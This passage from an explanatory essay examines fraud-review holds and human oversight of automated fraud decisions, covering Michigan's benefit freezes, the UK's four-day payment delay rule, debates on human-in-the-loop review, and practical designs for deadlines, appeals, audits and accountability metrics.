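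The agency answered that the law gave it three years to decide such a case, so the average one still had 779 days left. But even within that limit, a claimant who might have to repay several months' benefits lives with that uncertainty for as long as the file stays open, and after three years may struggle to find the payslips. The limit does not apply to suspected identity theft, according to Michigan News Source. In October 2023 the agency took on temporary staff partly to close identity cases left over from the height of the pandemic.

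Delay does not seem to have been the auditors' main concern. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) puts two findings first, more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims and up to $840 million in fraud penalties that the agency could still collect.

### When the pause itself stops the fraud

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim makes the payment, usually because someone has impersonated their bank or invented a seller or an investment. The thief often needs the victim to act before thinking it over or telling anyone. So a delay for review can prevent the loss even if the reviewer finds nothing, because the victim may change their mind or the bank may reach them by phone.

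UK banks normally have until the end of the next business day to complete a payment. Since 30 October 2024, the law has let them take up to four business days from receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty, as the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains. The suspicion must concern someone other than the payer, according to the law firm TLT's *FCA releases consultation on its approach to APP fraud*.

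The delay must be no longer than necessary, and the bank generally has to tell the customer the reason for it and how to resolve it. The FCA's draft guidance gave banks one business day to tell the customer, according to the law firm Freshfields. This explanation probably matters as much as the delay, since a victim who hears only that the payment is "processing" has no reason to reconsider. The FCA notes that the law permits banks to delay payments but doesn't require them to. Because the law requires grounds for suspicion, a bank couldn't use it to hold every transfer the way the Social Security Administration held whole categories of telephone claims.

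There is little public evidence about the rule's effect. A member of parliament asked the Treasury how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how many frauds it had interrupted. The minister replied in June 2026 that its use was a matter for payment providers to consider case by case (Blake, 2026, *Payments*).

The number of scams has fallen, at least by one measure. Victims made 126,000 claims for reimbursement between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. But banks also became liable to reimburse most victims of these scams in October 2024, which gave them a strong reason to improve all their defences, including those that involve no delay. The new liability may also have encouraged more victims to claim, in which case the real fall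 in scams was larger than 15%.

Losses, however, rose sharply in 2025, the rule's first full year, to more than £576 million, according to UK Finance (2026). Losses from impersonation scams, fake invoices and messages from a supposed chief executive fell to record lows, but losses rose from frauds that often start online with seemingly genuine goods, services or opportunities. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if pauses helped. A caller who insists that the money must move within the hour depends on haste, while someone who has believed in a fake investment for two months will probably still believe in it after four days. But UK Finance credits the improvement to investment in fraud prevention and to customer education, which fit the pattern equally well.

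Without better evidence, a bank can at least work out how effective a pause would need to be. Let p be the share of delayed payments that are scams, s the share of those scams that the pause stops, L the loss from a scam and D the cost of the delay to an honest customer. Leaving out staff time, the pause is worthwhile when

$$p\,s\,L>(1-p)\,D$$

Suppose a pause stops 30% of scams, and each transfer is £2,000. If one delayed transfer in five is a scam, the pause is worthwhile as long as it costs an honest customer less than £150. Few delays cost that much, though delaying the deposit on a flat might. If only one in a hundred is a scam, the limit drops to about £6, and a missed bill could easily cost more.

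### How to recognise a delay that adds nothing

An assessment of holds should start with how often they change the outcome the customer would have had without them. Releasing a legitimate payment after a week doesn't change the outcome, because the payment would have gone through anyway. Michigan's 200,000 cleared claims therefore measure the freeze's mistakes, while its benefits are the impostors it stopped. By this measure, the telephone check changed at most two outcomes in 110,000. A low rate doesn't settle whether holds are worthwhile, since stopping a few very large frauds can justify many short holds, but it does mean that each changed outcome has to prevent a large loss.

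The case files show whether new evidence arrived during the hold, such as a phone call, a payslip or a reply from another bank. If the reviewer used only the data the software had when it raised the alert, the wait was not useful, because she could have made the same decision on the first day. The review itself may still have been useful, because a person can interpret the same data differently.

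It also helps to compare the length of the hold with the time spent on useful investigation, when somebody was examining the case or waiting for an answer to a question they had asked. Meyette's documents took some time to reach the agency, but after they arrived, only three minutes of his remaining wait were useful.

A hold adds delay without benefit if it changes few outcomes, brings in no new evidence and lasts longer than the investigation. The exception is a pause that works by giving the customer time to think. Such a pause may add no new evidence to the files, and its benefit appears in the payments that customers cancel. Some customers will have cancelled out of annoyance, so the bank has to ask a sample of them why they cancelled.

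One part of a hold can pass this test while the rest fails. Suppose a bank delays 1,000 suspicious transfers for the full four days. On the first day its staff reach 900 of the customers, and 50 realise they are being cheated and cancel, which prevents 50 frauds. The other 850 confirm their payments and are asked nothing more, but each waits another three days, a total of 2,550 days. A few of them may be victims who still trust the thief, but unless the bank calls them again or learns something about the receiving account, it has little reason to expect a different answer on day four.

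## How to design a review queue that supports accountability

A bank could time its holds perfectly and still leave a customer unable to find out who stopped her transfer or why. For a review queue to support accountability, someone has to be responsible for each decision and able to correct it, and the customer needs reasons specific enough to dispute. The organisation also needs a record that lets it find the mistakes it keeps repeating.

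Accuracy alone doesn't make a fraud system accountable. A model that wrongly freezes one account in 10,000 may be more accurate than any team of analysts, but that doesn't help the owner of that account if nobody can tell her why it was frozen. Adding a reviewer isn't enough either, and some critics think it makes the problem worse.

### Who takes the blame

Keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, as Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes. The fullest case against relying on it comes from Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress an official's discretion to disagree with the software, and seven ask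 for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. (Some later rules, such as California's, are more specific.)

Green's first objection is that people are mostly bad at telling a model's good outputs from its bad ones, so their overrides often do harm. American judges, for instance, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial. His second objection is that if reviewers can't fix a flawed system, requiring them only makes it look safe. An agency can then adopt software that it would otherwise have had to repair or reject.

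The rule also shifts blame to people lower in the organization. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective did not make the decision to use it.

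In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generators, so operators inferred it from a tank, which stayed full. Managers had also tolerated problems from a clogged pipe for weeks.

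Elish studies a few famous accidents, which show that this can happen but not how often. It could also happen in fraud queues. HMRC staff, for example, suspended Child Benefit for eligible families after other people had removed the payroll check that could have alerted staff to the mistake.

### What defenders reply

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) defend human review in *Humans in the Loop*, but they suspect that many reviewers are there mainly to show that somebody has done something. They list nine jobs a reviewer might have, only some of which concern accuracy. A reviewer can also give reasons, treat the person affected with respect, slow down a process that moves too fast, or carry responsibility for the outcome. An organisation therefore has to decide what its reviewers are for before anyone can tell whether they are failing.

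They think a person can fairly be blamed for a decision if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. The fault in a moral crumple zone is therefore the mismatch between responsibility and control. An organisation can correct it by giving the reviewer more control or by holding the managers who kept it responsible.

The best reply on accuracy is still the child-welfare hotline, where staff overrode many mistaken scores. Green also mentions it, as an exception. After the county introduced the model, a larger share of the cases that staff chose to investigate led to services for the family, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). This before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's contribution from the staff's, but it gives no sign that the combination did harm. Crootof and colleagues also cite Michigan's lower error rate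 among cases with a human reviewer, but for the reasons given earlier, that is much weaker support.

Green argues that if a model needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for a model with a known fault. But fraud keeps changing, and a model that worked in January may be missing a new scam by June. Reviewers who phone customers are well placed to notice when this happens.

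The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Green doesn't want the software to decide alone. He wants an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of review works, and to publish the justification for public approval. A shop has no equivalent of public approval, but it can collect the evidence. Green seems right that having a reviewer doesn't prove that review works, but he is probably too pessimistic about reviewers who can get facts the software lacks.

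*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a way to check whether a reviewer has a fair chance. It holds that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to change what happens
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the system and the situation
- self-control, the ability to act on her own judgement and keep her attention on the task
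- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly

An analyst who meets three of them still fails. The organisation controls most of what decides whether she meets all four.

### Before the case reaches a reviewer

The first design decision is which consequences may take effect before a person reviews the case. A sensible rule is to allow this only when waiting would put the money out of reach, and to keep the consequence as small and easy to undo as possible. The imaginary marketplace described earlier froze all of a seller's payouts at once and left them frozen until another company acted. It could instead divide the consequences like this.

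| Consequence | Can it come before review? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the disputed payout | Yes | 24 hours, disputed amount only |
| Hold the seller's other payouts | No | An investigator must give a reason |
| Refuse an order in the review band | No | An analyst decides before dispatch |
| Add a card to the block list | No | The analyst confirms it separately from the refund |
| Close the seller's account | No | The seller has had a chance to reply |

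The marketplace would also need an agreement that lets its own investigators release the payout. HMRC's revised process follows the same principle, but its results are not yet known.

The queue should start collecting evidence as soon as it opens a case. The marketplace can ask the seller for a tracking number right away, so the reply arrives while the case is waiting for an analyst. The analyst's screen should show this material before the data the model has already used, and list the searches that returned nothing. This measure is better supported than most of the others, because facts the software lacked helped both the hotline's staff and Michigan's agency correct errors.

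### While the reviewer decides

The analyst then records a first judgement (approve, refuse or unsure) before seeing the score. Green counts this among the promising measures, in line with the experiments described earlier. It also gives the firm a record of how the score affects her decisions. If she changes her mind in 300 cases because of the score, and the firm later learns the truth about 200 of them, it can count how many of those 200 changes were right and how many were wrong.

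Asking analysts to judge a case before seeing the score takes extra time. The merchant's analysts worked faster when they had the score from the beginning. A busy team could ask for this first judgement on a random fifth of its cases and still learn how the score affects its decisions.

The reviewer also needs to be able to disagree with the software safely. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to have authority to override the software and to be confident that nobody would penalise them for it. This is advice, not a test result, but the reasoning is persuasive. If a manager questions every override and never questions a confirmation, an analyst who wants to avoid being questioned will confirm the software's decisions.

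A penalty can be as small as having to get a supervisor's approval, as the hotline staff did, or having to write down a reason for each override. Green lists both among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, although extra typing did discourage rejections in the experiment on emissions figures. It is probably safest to ask reviewers for one sentence whether they agree or disagree, so that both take the same amount of work.

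Training helps less than organisations often hope. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to check the software. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on awareness of the bias and makes the software provider responsible for enabling that awareness. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychological research also traces the bias to motivation and to the reviewer's organisation, which the provider doesn't control.

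The ICO's *Human review*, written for organisations that use AI, recommends a manageable caseload but sets no number of minutes per review. The right number depends on the case. A firm can work it out by timing a few dozen thorough reviews, including the phone calls, and then staff for that figure rather than the pace its analysts have gradually adopted.

Average review times can hide cases that reviewers neglect. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that some employers rubber-stamped the scores of low-scoring job applicants, or didn't look at those applicants at all. A fraud analyst may similarly refuse alerts with very high scores at a glance. Those refusals will usually be right, so a short review time alone is weak evidence of neglect, but the firm should test the analyst's accuracy on those alerts separately.

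Reviewers also have to care about the result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, suggests that reviewers are more likely to have the right intentions when they find their work satisfying. Telling them how their cases turned out would be an easy first step.

### When time runs out

Each hold needs a deadline based on how much harm the delay would cause. A frozen wage account might get four hours, and a held order for headphones might get two days. Waits lengthen steeply as a team approaches capacity, so the firm has to staff for its busy days if it wants to meet the deadlines on those days.

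The queue also needs a rule for cases that expire. For a hold on someone's money, the better default is usually release, unless a named investigator renews the hold and writes down what she is waiting for. Requiring renewal keeps a hold from continuing only because nobody has looked at the case.

A thief who learns that the marketplace automatically approves every order after 24 hours can flood the queue and wait. Large or linked cases should therefore go to a senior reviewer shortly before they expire. The firm should also log every expired case as an automatic decision.

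### Reasons and appeals

The reason given to the account holder should include a fact they can dispute. A courier told only "We found fraudulent activity" has nothing to answer. If the notice says "You marked four orders as delivered on 3 May while your phone was more than 300 metres from the address", he can send the delivery photographs or explain that he left his phone on his bike. The platform can disclose this without revealing how it weighs distance against other signals, although couriers who steal orders may learn to take their phones to the address to avoid detection.

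Reasons from a person matter to the public. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. They also warn that a reviewer who doesn't understand why the software reached a result can only rationalise it afterwards. A software agent that writes fluent reasons for its errors poses the same risk, so the reviewer should record which fact decided the case before any software drafts the letter.

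An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the first decision and doesn't report to the person who did. The reviewer should read the customer's evidence first and the original decision last. In the UK, organisations must let people contest significant automated decisions, and the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* says they must apply this and the other safeguards consistently, not case by case at their discretion.

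Green criticizes appeals for putting the work on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can object or can't afford to. Michigan's experience supports this criticism, since nobody had appealed the roughly 44,000 fraud findings that the agency eventually withdrew.

Appeals can still correct far more than the appealed cases if the organisation uses each successful appeal to look for similar errors. The appeal reviewer should record why the original decision was wrong (a bad record, a faulty rule, a careless reading or new evidence) and check a few similar cases that nobody contested. If most of those are wrong too, the organisation can reopen the whole group without waiting for complaints.

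### What to measure

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a low rate alone doesn't show whether analysts are checking the cases. Setting a target would make the rate less informative, because analysts could meet it by overriding at random. A better test, described in Data Protection Report's summary of the 2019 advice, is for monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed the cases.

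The share of overrides that proved right is more informative, but it covers only the cases reviewers changed, so it leaves out every error they confirmed.

Known-answer cases fill that gap if enough of them contain a software error. If the software is wrong in 5% of alerts, a thousand ordinary old cases would include only about 50 errors. Analysts who caught 35 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 57% to 83%. A firm can plant more errors to get a more precise estimate, but planting many may also change what analysts expect to find. The ICO suggests a related exercise called mystery shopping, which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Old cases can't test the phone call because the customer isn't there to answer.

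In a blind second review, another analyst decides a random sample of cases without seeing the score or the first decision. Raw agreement between the two flatters them. If each refuses 20% of orders, they would agree on 68% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Two analysts who agree on 84% of these orders have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low value means that the customer's outcome depends on who opened the file, which is a failure of accountability whoever was right. A high value doesn't prove accuracy, because both analysts may follow the same faulty rule.

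Random audits cover the decisions that no analyst saw. Because a simple random sample of automatic approvals contains few missed frauds, the firm should take more of its sample from just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for this. Automatic refusals are fewer than approvals and more often wrong. If staff contact 300 refused customers and establish that 60 were honest, about 20% of refusals were mistakes, give or take four or five percentage points. That margin doesn't account for customers who don't reply or thieves who claim to be honest.

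### Why a refusal hides its own mistakes

A fraudulent order that a shop approves usually leads to a dispute, but a refused order leaves the same record whether the customer was honest or a thief. An analyst who overturns a refusal will therefore eventually find out whether she was right, but one who refuses an order won't, whether she is overturning an approval or confirming a refusal.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects the model, because training only on approved orders provides no data on how the refused ones would have turned out. If the model wrongly rates customers who have just moved house as high risk, it refuses their orders and so never gets the data that would correct the error.

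A firm can get that evidence by approving a small random share of the orders it would normally refuse. Suppose a shop refuses 20,000 orders a month and releases 1% of them, chosen by lot. Of those 200 orders, 80 turn out to be fraudulent and 120 are good. The shop can then estimate that about 12,000 of its refusals were good orders, with a plausible range of 10,600 to 13,400. If the chance of release varies between orders, each good order counts for one divided by its own chance e_i:

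$$\text{good orders refused}\approx\sum_{\text{released and good}}\frac{1}{e_i}$$

Compared with refusing an order, releasing it costs the shop pM − (1−p)W on average, where p is the chance of fraud, M is the cost of a missed fraud and W is the cost of a wrongful refusal. The earlier figures for a 200-euro order were M = 600 euros and W = 160 euros. At those figures, the 80 frauds cost the shop 48,000 euros and the 120 good orders save it 19,200, so releasing the orders to get the month's evidence costs 28,800 euros, or 144 euros per order.

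To test its refusals at a lower cost, the shop should release mostly orders just above the 21% cutoff, where it is also least sure that it is right. A release costs nothing on average at the cutoff, 30 euros at a 25% chance of fraud, and 448 euros at 80%. What the shop learns can also earn back this money. If 57 of 60 released orders from people who have just moved prove to be good, the shop has found a group of customers it should stop refusing.

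Some releases would never be justified. A stolen card causes its owner trouble even if she gets the money back, and a transfer to a fraudster could take somebody's savings. A firm should cap the amount and release only payments for which it would bear the loss, could refund the victim quickly, and has no legal duty to block. It also shouldn't refuse payments from randomly chosen honest customers to see what they do.

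A gentler option for platforms and benefit agencies is to leave a random sample of suspected accounts open, or keep paying a random sample of suspected claims, while someone investigates each one thoroughly. Honest couriers and claimants in the sample lose nothing. If an agency suspects that an impostor is collecting the money, it should investigate before paying.

### Two hundred overrides

Suppose a team reviews 10,000 alerts and overrides the software in 200 of them. Later evidence shows that 150 of the overrides corrected errors and 50 introduced them, for a net gain of 100 corrections. At three minutes per alert, the review took 500 hours, or five hours for each net correction. The team spent 490 of those hours on the 9,800 alerts where it agreed with the software.

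Whether five hours is a good price depends on which errors they were. With G for the value of a right override and L for the cost of a wrong one, the gain before wages is

$$150\,G-50\,L$$

which is negative once a wrong override costs more than three times what a right one saves. Using the same 200-euro orders, the 200 overrides could all have gone in either direction.

| What the overrides did | Gain from 150 right ones | Loss from 50 wrong ones | Net, before wages |
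|---|---|---|---|
| Approved orders that the software would refuse | €24,000 | €30,000 | −€6,000 |
| Refused orders that the software would approve | €90,000 | €8,000 | +€82,000 |

In the first row, the analysts were right three times out of four and still lost the shop money, because each fraud they let through cost as much as nearly four rescued customers were worth. At an assumed 30 euros an hour, wages add another 15,000 euros to the loss. In the second row, the same record leaves 67,000 euros after wages. (The shop could not fill in the second row from its payment records alone, since those overrides ended in refusals.)

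The net loss in the first row would become a gain if wrongful refusals did customers more harm. If each one did 600 euros of harm, as it might to somebody waiting for rent money, the same overrides would be worth 60,000 euros before subtracting reviewers' wages. A shop would then keep this review only if it counted customers' losses as well as its own.

The team also can't use the 200 overrides to estimate how many errors the analysts confirmed. For that, it could have a second analyst thoroughly investigate 400 of the 9,800 confirmed alerts. If 14 of them prove wrong, the first review missed roughly 340 errors, with a plausible range of about 170 to 520. The analysts would then have caught only about 150 of the software's roughly 490 mistakes, or 31%.

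### From one error to a changed rule

Correcting a single case helps one person. If a rule caused the error, the software will repeat it, and another analyst will spend three minutes on the next case and perhaps miss the mistake.

Suppose a courier shows on appeal that he delivered four orders to a block of flats where tall buildings distort the satellite signal. The platform could follow up like this.

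1. The appeal reviewer records the cause as a misleading location trace and not merely as "appeal upheld".
2. An analyst searches for other alerts from the same streets. She finds 400 in three months, of which further checks clear 340.
3. The team drafts a new rule, under which a location trace from those streets raises an alert only if the delivery photograph is missing.
4. It replays the old alerts under the new rule. The rule would have prevented 310 of the 340 false alerts and missed four of the 60 real thefts.
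5. The owner of the rule decides whether that exchange is acceptable, records the decision and sets a date to check the results.
6. The platform reopens the cases of couriers it deactivated under the old rule, including those who never appealed.

The fourth step matters because a fix that looks obvious from one sympathetic case can let thieves through. Random audits after the change can show whether this is happening, but alerts can't, because the new rule raises fewer of them.

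A firm should retrain its model on outcomes that it has confirmed, such as disputed payments, released orders and cases that a second reviewer investigated. Training on overrides as if they were all correct would be quicker, but it would also teach the model the reviewers' mistakes. The Dutch benefits agency ran this risk when it trained its model on caseworkers' decisions. The ICO's *Human review* warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can corrupt the system, and recommends logging their decisions and having a way to overturn them.

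The ICO also suggests having a fallback ready, such as a return to manual decisions, in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system. Someone needs the authority to use that fallback, and investigators with caseloads, like those in Michigan, normally lack it.

Each fraud rule should have a named manager who receives the counts of overrides, successful appeals and audit errors, and who must respond to any reported pattern of errors within a fixed time. If she learns in March that a location rule is flagging honest couriers for fraud and the rule is still running in June, she is responsible for the false flags in June, while the analysts who confirmed them are responsible only for what they could have seen in the file.
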